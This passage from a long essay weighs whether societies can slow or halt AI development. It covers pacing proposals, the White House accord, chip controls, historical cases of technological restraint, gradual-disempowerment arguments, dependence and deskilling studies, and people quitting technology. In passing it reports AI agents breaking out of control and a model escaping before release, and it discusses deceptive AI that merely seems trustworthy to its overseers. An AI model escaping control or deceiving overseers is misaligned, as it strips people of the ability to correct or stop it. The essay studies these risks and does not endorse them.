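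Evaluators reduce d, which in the payoff tables is how long a company can cheat unnoticed, so the first step is valuable even though it slows nobody down. The last step conflicts with another of Amodei's aims. He insists that no slowdown may let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter limits on China's access to chips. China has little reason to join an agreement whose proponents want to keep it in second place.

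Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, agreed with the call and also promised to admit evaluators. By November, Zvi was describing OpenAI's evaluators as "somewhat embedded". Elon Musk also supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit misuse by customers but would not delay the loss-of-control transition, since a model can get out of control before anyone sells it, as one did in July.

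Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. It argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and societies do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set an example. It accepts that the example can spread good practices, but argues that Anthropic also makes its rivals race harder, and that its practices are not nearly good enough to make up for this. Both effects appeared in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators and the two companies released competing models within weeks of each other.

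The American government preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

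CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the six companies agreed with officials on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither commitment limits how fast the companies may improve their models. A court might go further, since Florida has asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without additional safeguards.

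The United States and China have agreed on less. After a summit in late September, they announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said the channel might cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve at present.

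Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent added that American companies needed to keep their lead. The two leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their agreement on military decisions does not limit how fast companies can develop AI.

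### Whether technology follows its own logic

People who expect all such attempts to fail can draw on an older thesis, that technology develops by its own logic and nobody steers it. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, made this case in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is efficient, from machines to advertising and office routines. Once people judge methods by their efficiency, he argued, they no longer really choose between them. They adopt the most efficient one, and anyone who rejects it falls behind. People also use more technique to solve the problems that techniques cause, so the whole system grows without anyone intending it to.

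The AI race fits this description well. Companies expect to lose if they hold back. When agents broke out, one of OpenAI's responses was to have other agents look for security holes.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, examined the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), though he did not believe that machines had wills of their own. He described "technological drift", in which many separate decisions add up to a result that nobody chose, and "reverse adaptation", in which people change their aims to suit the tools they have. A school that buys software to mark essays, for example, may end up teaching pupils to write whatever the software marks highly.

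Historians of technology object that development looks inevitable mainly in hindsight. David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and neglect what people actually used. Most inventions fail, and old technologies often survive alongside new ones or come back. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie concluded in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that nuclear missiles became more accurate because particular organisations wanted accuracy, argued for it and paid for it, while others had different priorities, rather than through some natural process.

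Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, took a position between the two sides. He thought that people can easily shape a young technology, but that it gains "momentum" as companies invest in it and workers build careers on it. He believed people can still change a mature system, but with increasing effort.

MacKenzie also compared steady technical progress to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies invest heavily to keep up with the progress they expect from their rivals. The belief that nobody can stop AI can fulfil itself too. In the second payoff table, a company that is sure the others will race does best to race as well, so a widespread belief that an agreement is hopeless would help to prevent one. Even Ellul wrote, in the foreword to the American edition, that the process would become inevitable only if people gave up resisting it.

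### Three cases of restraint

Societies have limited or given up useful technologies in several cases, so technology can sometimes be held back, though none of these cases closely matches AI.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or stockpiling them. Biological weapons resemble AI in that the same laboratories and skills serve both peaceful and forbidden work, which makes cheating hard to detect. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Most countries have nevertheless stayed out of a biological arms race.

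The countries that gave up biological weapons had less to lose than AI developers do. Many military officers doubted that the weapons would be much use in battle, since germs spread unpredictably and act slowly, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. No large industry depended on selling biological weapons, whereas a ban on more capable AI would stop some of the world's richest companies from developing their main product.

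The agreement on ozone-destroying chemicals was more successful. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund later helped poorer members with the cost, so countries no longer had much to gain by refusing to join.

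As with AI, a few companies made most of the CFCs, and the harm crossed borders. Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that somebody was producing one of the banned gases again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no comparable evidence in the air. The larger difference is that manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, so people kept their refrigerators. AI companies have no substitute that offers the same advantage over rivals without the danger. Irving's point about the unused potential of existing models suggests, however, that customers would lose less from a halt than the companies would.

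Japan's move away from firearms is the most famous example of a country largely giving up a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family took power in the early seventeenth century, its government confined most gun-making to a few places under official control. Armies hardly used guns for the next two centuries. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) presents this as evidence that a society can abandon an advanced weapon and still prosper.

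Later historians, including David Howell, have shown that the Japanese never gave guns up completely. Villagers kept many to protect crops from animals, and lords kept stocks in their castles. Armies stopped using guns mostly because the wars had ended. The Tokugawa did control gunmaking through a few workshops, and similarly only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. But they had already defeated their rivals at home and allowed little contact with foreigners, so they had nobody to race against. Japan was far behind when American warships arrived in 1853, and it hurried to rearm. A country that gave up advanced AI on its own would face foreign rivals from the start.

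### Chips, data centres and power

A government that wanted to halt frontier development would not have to watch every programmer, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of equipment. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work, would perform about 3 × 10^21 useful operations in 90 days. A training run of 10^26 operations, which is no longer especially large, would therefore need about 32,000 such chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes.

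Very few companies can supply that equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Stopping either would prevent the world's computing power from growing much, but developers could keep using their existing chips for several years.

Closing data centres or cutting off their electricity would stop training at once, but it would also stop any other services that run in the same buildings. Governments could instead leave the data centres open, require a licence for large training runs, and send inspectors to look for unlicensed ones. This would cause the least disruption, and inspections could provide the fast checking that a conditional agreement needs.

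Governments already restrict access to chips, though so far they have done so to win the AI race. On 16 November the United States announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. Some chips still get past the controls, and Zvi mentions allegations that companies smuggled billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China.

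Restricting chip sales to China may weaken the supplying countries' control over AI development. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, but AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that they have ordered few while they try to develop their own chips. He thinks they are many years behind. If they catch up, a halt to AI development will need China's consent as well as that of the countries that control the chip supply today.

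Control over chips will also weaken as training requires fewer of them. If the number needed falls threefold each year, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today will take about 1,200 in three years, and those would be much easier to hide. A halt would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller data centres, or research on training methods as well. Control over chips could probably delay dangerous AI for years but not forever. However, getting back across Russell's earlier threshold requires only enough delay to make L longer than S.

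## The argument that people now depend on AI too much to turn it off

Even if governments and companies could halt AI, they might not dare to, because too much else would stop working. *AI Has Already Escaped*, an undated blog post, goes further. It argues that AI, without breaking out of anywhere, has spread so far into search engines, code editors and office software that it is now part of how people think and decide, and that nobody can "turn it off" any more.

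The post gives no evidence that turning AI off would do serious harm. It also confuses tracing how AI influenced a decision, which may be very hard, with cutting the power to the computers that run it, which is much easier. Older versions of the argument better explain why people might be unable to do without their machines.

### Forster's Machine

Butler had imagined machines slowly going from servants to masters, while the English novelist E. M. Forster imagined them breaking down. In Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation at the press of a button.

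These people give up control voluntarily, in small steps that seem reasonable to them. They abolish the respirators they need to visit the surface because advanced thinkers consider such visits vulgar and unlikely to produce ideas. A few lecturers complain, but they give in when they find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating if they compile it from earlier lectures. After that, almost nobody can find out what the outside world is like. Each engineer knows one part of the Machine, but the people who understood all of it are dead.

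In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people complain about faulty music, mouldy fruit and stinking bath water, and then get used to them. Their complaints go to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, and the committee eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Later the communication system fails all over the world, the light and air give out, and the people underground die. Kuno, one of the few rebels, says he has met others who still live on the surface.

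By Chin and colleagues' account of control, the people in the story have stopped sensing their surroundings, have no working model of the system they rely on, and cannot cope with a disturbance. They die because they depend on the Machine and it stops by itself, even though it has no goals of its own and nobody tries to turn it off.

### Kaczynski's passage

The best-known later version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. He got his manifesto published by threatening more bombings. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read a passage from it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which named the writer only on the next page. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend,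 the computer scientist David Gelernter. But Joy saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and thought he had to confront it.

It goes as follows.

1. Suppose that machines can do everything better than people can.
2. People let the machines make more and more decisions, because this brings better results.
3. Society becomes so complex that people are no longer able to make the decisions that keep it running.
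4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

In this account, people never choose to hand over power, and the machines never seize it. In the passage's other scenario, people keep control of the machines, but those people are a small elite who no longer need anyone else's work.

The first step is a supposition that was false in 2000 and is still false in 2026, since people do most of the world's work. The third step is also weaker than it looks, because people, like the owner of the delivery company, can stay in control without making every decision themselves, as long as they can recognise bad results and change the arrangement.

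AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) makes a similar case, in which AI ends up making most decisions because it makes them better than people do. It also gives the main counterargument, that people already own software far superior to them and have not lost power to it. A driver, for instance, still chooses the destination when a route planner chooses every turn. This is less reassuring when people also ask software what goals they should have.

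### Joy's remedy and Kurzweil's reply

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves, and because small groups might one day need only knowledge to misuse them. He dismissed escaping into space, and he thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. So he proposed relinquishment, in which societies would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, on a scale never tried before. Scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take and expose colleagues who broke it.

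He did not think it was too late. He wrote that the last chance to assert control was approaching fast, but that people had not yet tried.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers, which he had helped bring to Joy's attention, but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that people with cancer would lose future treatments, countries that abstained would ruin themselves economically, and research would continue in secret among less responsible people, including terrorists. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would forbid particular designs. For example, engineers could agree never to build a machine that can reproduce in the natural environment, or could make every self-replicating machine get its copying instructions from a secure central computer.

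Kurzweil also quotes another passage by Kaczynski, on how the good and bad parts of technology depend on one another, and agrees that they are deeply entangled. This is in tension with his reply, because the more entangled they are, the harder it is to remove one design and keep the rest. His proposal works best for designs that nobody uses yet. So does Joy's, since a society that gives up something it has never had does not need to replace it. Both kinds of relinquishment become harder with each year of use, because people come to depend more on the technology.

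### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the most developed version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that large institutions serve people because, until now, those institutions have needed people to function.

Companies need workers, and they need customers with wages to spend, so they profit by making what people want. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If citizens strike or rebel, the state loses money and strength, so rulers have a reason to listen. Oil-rich countries are a warning, because governments that live off oil income often give citizens less say. Culture depends on people too. Ideas spread when people adopt them and pass them on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out.

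AI could weaken all three ties. If machines do the work, companies can grow without paying wages, and they can sell more to one another and less to people. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for administration and policing can ignore its citizens and still function. AI systems could also produce most of what people read, watch and talk to, and ideas that harm people could spread among machines without healthy human believers.

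Each loss then makes the others worse. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for weaker limits on it, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have a reason to agree. People may also learn from a culture made largely by AI to see human judgement as inefficient. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push aside anyone who resists, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge will be slower and poorer. They think this process could become effectively irreversible even if nobody intended it and no AI system tried to seize power.

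Whether people's loss of influence would accelerate or level off depends on how much further loss each loss causes. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose leads, through politics and culture, to a further loss of g points. If g is 0.5, an initial loss of 10 points causes further losses of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20. If g is 1.2, the first four losses are 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3 points, about 54 in total, and the losses continue to grow. Nobody has measured g, and it could change from one decade to the next.

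### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises the argument for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He points out that people react to what they think is happening to them and organise against it. A slide into catastrophe without serious opposition would not resemble the history of any earlier technology. In the example, resistance could bring g below 1. He expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, so his alternative is not necessarily peaceful.

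This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but it does not show that the resistance would win. Kulveit and colleagues also have an answer to part of it. Strikes are among the strongest tools ordinary people have, but they achieve little when the employer can do without the strikers.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, objects in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the argument does not explain how *all* humans would lose power. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and machines, and would receive the income from AI. As rich consumers, they would still influence what culture gets made. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would be few enough to coordinate, and honest AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power among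 humans, unless the AI is misaligned. He guesses that disempowerment of everyone by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

Whether a human elite or AI held control would make little difference to most people. Those without capital or office would lose their influence either way, and they might find the elite no easier to remove than a machine. But the difference matters for the claim that *humanity* has lost control for good, because a few people still in charge can change course, or others can force them to.

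Defenders of the argument reply that legal ownership does not guarantee control. British tax officials work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, and culture shapes what rich consumers want. Critics have answered that the example of the king is limited because English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. One was executed after a civil war, and another was deposed in a revolution.

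Davidson's reliance on honest advisers is a weak point in his case. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has compared people supervising a smarter AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire someone to run it (AI Impacts). Every applicant wants the job, and the child cannot tell the trustworthy ones from those who just interview well. Davidson's argument assumes that people have solved this problem, which remains unsolved in 2026.

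He also argues that a slow process leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if it served their interests better than they do themselves. Both points are reasonable, but the extra time helps only if people keep the means to respond, and it is unclear who would notice if the AI stopped serving people's interests.

One proposed solution is corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commenter argued that corrigibility, in one sense of the word, would solve the problem. It would let people turn the system off, but those who could not eat without the system would still hesitate to do so.

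### How far people depend on AI now

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population. In 2026, 22% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. AI companies rely on it far more. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026.

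Use is a poor measure of dependence, however. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that by the middle of 2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Most American firms still report no use of AI, although some of them probably rely on it unknowingly through their suppliers. Even at Anthropic, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code before February 2025. Going back to writing nearly all of it themselves would be slow and expensive for its engineers, but they were doing so less than two years ago and have had little time to forget how.

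The ties that Kulveit and colleagues describe also remain. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of the US federal government's revenue. Some of that came from investments, but most came from people's pay, so the government still needs its citizens to work.

Outages give a more direct test. On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT failed for many users for much of the day. Reports described delayed work and annoyed customers, some of whom switched to a competitor. Failures of the cloud services that AI runs on have done more damage. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted banks, messaging apps, games and home security cameras for up to 15 hours. According to Amazon, an automated system had left an important address record empty and could not fix the error, so engineers had to correct it by hand. Amazon still had staff who knew how to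 repair the system, unlike the people in Forster's story.

On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, made ChatGPT, Claude and many other sites unavailable for several hours. The cause was an oversized file for a machine-learning system that identifies bots. Counts of AI users leave out this kind of dependence, because few of the people who lost access knew that they relied on that system.

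The longest test of this dependence came in June 2026, when Anthropic deliberately disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and users had to manage without them for almost three weeks. Users could turn to other models, so this shows that people can manage without one leading model. It is little evidence of whether they could manage without all of them, which nobody has tried, even for a day.

An attack on airport software in September 2025 suggests what a wider failure might look like. Staff at several European airports checked in passengers by hand, which worked but was slow and had far less capacity than the software. Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one Monday's departures.

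### Lost skills

A manual fallback works only if somebody still knows how to do the job. The most widely reported evidence that AI erodes skills is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors then used AI for some examinations and not for others.

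The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

| | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The drop could be serious for patients, since a missed adenoma may become cancerous.

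But this was an observational study, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved before they began using it. The difference could be due to chance, but it would be odd if lost skill were the only problem. The study also covered just three months of AI use and did not test whether practice would restore the doctors' performance.

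An experiment in Turkish secondary schools has a stronger design. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand pupils to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Compared with the group without AI, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better during practice and about the same in the exam, so the harm depended heavily on how the tool worked.

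These pupils had not learned a skill, while the Polish doctors may have lost one they already had. Failure to learn a skill may be harder to reverse over a generation. A hospital can ask experienced doctors to practise without AI, but not once everyone who learned to work without it has retired.

Airlines have dealt with this for longer. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact after years of using automation, but many struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and to recognise failed instruments, the skills that matter most when the automation goes wrong. Airlines and regulators respond with simulator training and by encouraging pilots to fly by hand when it is safe, which costs money but is plainly possible.

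### When costly becomes impossible

Kaczynski's passage covers only what happens if people turn off everything at once. A sudden shutdown can be dangerous even when the dependence is reversible. Suppose a town's water plant runs on AI, and its reservoirs hold enough treated water for two days. If staff can start the pumps by hand within six hours, switching off the AI is a nuisance. If the company has removed the manual controls and would need three months to rebuild them, switching off the AI tomorrow would be a disaster, but the town could rebuild the controls first and then switch it off.

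Dependence becomes irreversible only if something also prevents the rebuilding. For example, the town might have nobody left who could design the controls, or the AI's owners might forbid the work and be strong enough to enforce the ban. Competition could also prevent it if every town that went back to manual pumps lost its industry to its neighbours, but a national law that applied to all towns could remove that obstacle.

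Several changes would suggest that a society was moving from one condition to the other.

| | Costly to reverse | Close to impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Workers are out of practice | Nobody can do the work or teach it |
| Manual fallback | It exists but handles less | Nobody could rebuild it without the AI |
| Understanding | Specialists can explain the parts and how they connect | Only AI systems can diagnose a fault |
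| Authority | Officials can order a shutdown, at a political price | No person or institution can give an order that others will carry out |
| Maintenance | People make and repair the machines | Machines make and repair one another |

The evidence in 2026 fits the left-hand column. The doctors and pupils did worse without AI, but they did not become helpless. Engineers repaired the cloud services, and when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, the company obeyed. But a society could become much more dependent on AI without noticing, because people rarely use a fallback while the main system works. Governments could check by running hospitals, power grids and payment systems without AI for a few days each year and measuring how much of the normal service continues.

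## Giving up AI and digital technology as an individual

People who think society relies too much on AI can act without waiting for a government. Some refuse to use AI tools, others exchange a smartphone for a phone that only makes calls and sends texts, and a few leave the internet. They are going against the trend in social media use. Panorama's *Sempre più persone vogliono sparire da Internet* cites an April 2026 count of 5.79 billion active social media identities, 5.4% more than a year earlier, though one person can have several.

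### People who left in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. José Briones, who has long advocated using less digital technology, answered him in the essay *How To Stop Worrying About the AI Future*. In the essay's Czech translation, *Jak se přestat trápit budoucností s AI*, Briones (2026) calls life offline the only refuge left in a world built by large AI companies.

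Briones thinks new technologies follow a pattern. Promoters promise miracles, and then the technology pushes aside the most vulnerable people. A small resistance movement forms but loses for lack of money. The technology becomes normal, people's abilities weaken, and those who refused it end up best off. His main example is the car, which drove children off the streets and made distances too great to walk. People who now choose to live in walkable cities benefit. Briones owns a car and happily drives it. He objects only when people can't live a normal life without a technology.

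This doesn't answer Coxon's warning, because people have to survive AI to benefit from having refused it. Briones includes nuclear weapons among the earlier crises that were supposed to end the world, but individuals can't escape a nuclear war by refusing to have nuclear weapons. The car example also depends on more than personal choice, because a family that sells its car gets a walkable street only if the city builds one.

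According to Belshaw's *Retiring from tech to work at Home Depot*, Chad Whitacre was head of open source at the software company Sentry. On 28 May he published scans of a typewritten letter saying that he was leaving the industry and the internet. Willison's *30th May 2026* (2026) quotes it at length. In the letter, Whitacre calls AI "the last straw" and says he wants to be "AI Amish", living roughly as people did in 1980. He will still drive and use electric light, because they don't turn him into something he hates.

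In February Whitacre had described using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for more than 12 hours on each of three days. He found it intoxicating. When he unplugged for a long weekend, he felt as if another "person", owned by a company, had been sharing his thoughts. His letter also argues that withdrawing benefits others, because people who live apart preserve a way of life that everyone else "may need again someday".

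In *My Retreat From AI*, Adams, who has worked in technology for almost 25 years, describes replacing his smartphone with a flip phone and limiting his computer use to weekdays. He still likes AI assistants for routine code but dislikes AI in music, art and conversation, and he suspects that many people talk to language models more than to other people. But most of his essay is about phones and how endless feeds and unpredictable rewards make them hard to put down. He wants more time for his family, knitting and leatherwork.

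*I wish you the best in the Offline* (Rupert, 2026) describes two more developers who gave up some technology. One, called Salma, left the internet after a job that required her to chase metrics and be a public face every day. The other, known as Brett Codes, gave up AI out of conviction.

Of these five people, only Briones starts from the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and much of his case is about ordinary harms to people's abilities and communities. The others mostly care about attention, work, or how technology changes them. Five people are too few to generalize from, and they don't represent those who gave up technology without writing about it. Still, most of their reasons would be just as good if AI were fully under control.

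People who give up AI or digital technology also have different goals. Adams wants to protect his own mind and family life. Others refuse AI because they don't want to take part in something they think is wrong, or because they hope to put pressure on the companies that build it. Giving up the technology can achieve one of these goals without helping with the others.

### Protecting one's own mind

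*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of something close to what Adams did. The 467 participants, whose average age was 32, were iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online with a computer. A randomly chosen group started at once, and the rest used their phones as usual for two weeks before starting.

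Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Participants answered questions about their wellbeing and about symptoms such as anxiety and depression. They took a five-minute attention test, in which they pressed a key for pictures of cities but not for mountains. On average, the first group improved on all three measures, while the waiting group improved on none. When the waiting group blocked its phones, it improved by similar amounts. The table gives the share of people who improved during the first two weeks.

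| Measure | Phone internet blocked | Normal access |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 75% | 47% |
| Mental health | 68% | 52% |
| Sustained attention | 59% | 46% |

Castelo and colleagues report that 91% of participants improved on at least one measure after blocking internet access on their phones. That figure overstates the effect of blocking, because about half of the people who kept normal access also improved on each measure. If the measures varied independently, about 86% of that group would have improved on at least one, though the measures probably overlap, which would make the real figure lower. The average changes are better evidence. Wellbeing rose by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale in the group that blocked access and by 0.09 in the other, a difference of about 0.3.

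The researchers compare the gain in attention to reversing ten years of ageing, and note that depression symptoms improved by more than they typically do with antidepressants. But antidepressant trials compare the drug with a placebo, and this trial had none. Participants knew the study was about smartphones and wellbeing, and 83% were already motivated to use their phones less. Castelo and colleagues accept that expectations may explain part of the effect, though it is harder to improve on an attention test just by expecting to.

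Only 266 of the 467 participants set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of the total, kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The main results include people who did not comply but completed the surveys, so even partial blocking seems to help. But about a third of participants dropped out, and they had started with worse mental health and attention. Adrian Ward, one of the researchers, suggests in McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that employers could offer such apps but should let workers decide whether to use them.

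Cutting down may work better than giving up completely. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes an earlier German trial, in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups benefited, but four months later the effects were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down.

None of this tests giving up AI. Castelo and colleagues' participants could use ChatGPT on a laptop throughout. Part of the benefit seems to have come from spending more time with other people, exercising and outdoors, so someone who gives up chatbots but keeps scrolling might gain nothing. Two weeks is also too short to show how years offline affect a person's friendships or career.

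Briones links to a study about AI, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. One would expect this from people who had not written all the sentences, and it does not show lasting damage. The Turkish school experiment is stronger evidence that AI can hinder learning. But the chatbot that only gave hints did no clear harm, so a learner may only need to avoid asking AI for answers.

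### Whether one customer makes a difference

One objection to cancelling a subscription to hurt an AI company is that the company has millions of customers and will do the same things without this one. Philosophers have long debated this objection, mostly as it applies to meat and carbon emissions.

Shelly Kagan replies in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) with an argument about thresholds. If a butcher orders chickens 25 at a time, most customers who decide not to buy one change nothing, but about one in 25 prevents an order for 25 birds. Since nobody knows which customer that will be, the expected effect of each refusal is to spare one chicken.

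The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $1 million less on computing for every 10,000 subscribers it loses. One cancellation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing a threshold, so the expected reduction is

(1 / 10,000) × $1,000,000 = $100

Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that a customer can't assume the odds are this good. Real supply chains have waste and spare stock, which absorb small changes in demand. An AI company may order its chips a year ahead from forecasts and keep some spare capacity. If one cancellation has only a 1 in 10 million chance of changing an order, the expected reduction is 10 cents. The average effect of all customers may still be large, but one customer's expected effect may be far below it.

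Defenders of Kagan answer that spare capacity only moves the threshold. If losing a million subscribers would reduce spending by $100 million, each cancellation reduces it by $100 on average, even if nearly all of them have no effect. This argument holds when a customer has no idea how close the next threshold is, but it also assumes that losing subscribers reduces spending at all. A company that is short of chips will give the freed capacity to someone else, and investors may pay for new data centres regardless of what this year's customers do. These are the main reasons to doubt that cancelling slows AI development at present.

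For some harms, even the average effect is tiny. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Someone who gave up 20 such requests a day would save about 1.75 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what an American home uses in an hour and a half. The figure excludes model training, and agents that work for hours use much more. Still, a person could reduce their own electricity use more by turning down the heating.

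Julia Nefsky rejects the idea that an act must make a difference to be worth doing. In a 2011 reply to Kagan, she argued that some harms have no threshold. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a tank, and ten thousand thirsty people share it. No single pint noticeably relieves anyone's thirst, but the pints together relieve everyone's.

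In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that a pint of water poured into a shared tank for thirsty people can help even if that pint alone makes no difference. It helps if it is part of what relieves their thirst, and if the tank might have ended up with too little because too few people contributed. A pint poured into a tank that is certain to be full doesn't help. Similarly, refusing AI can help change what companies do, as long as it is still open whether enough people will refuse. Someone who thinks humans have permanently lost control of AI can't use this argument to defend refusal as a way of regaining it, because they think the outcome is already settled.

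Nefsky's account gives a person a reason to act but doesn't measure how strong that reason is. Someone with one free evening a week may help more by campaigning for a law than by avoiding chatbots, but needs an estimate like Kagan's or Budolfson's to compare the two.

### Refusing to take part

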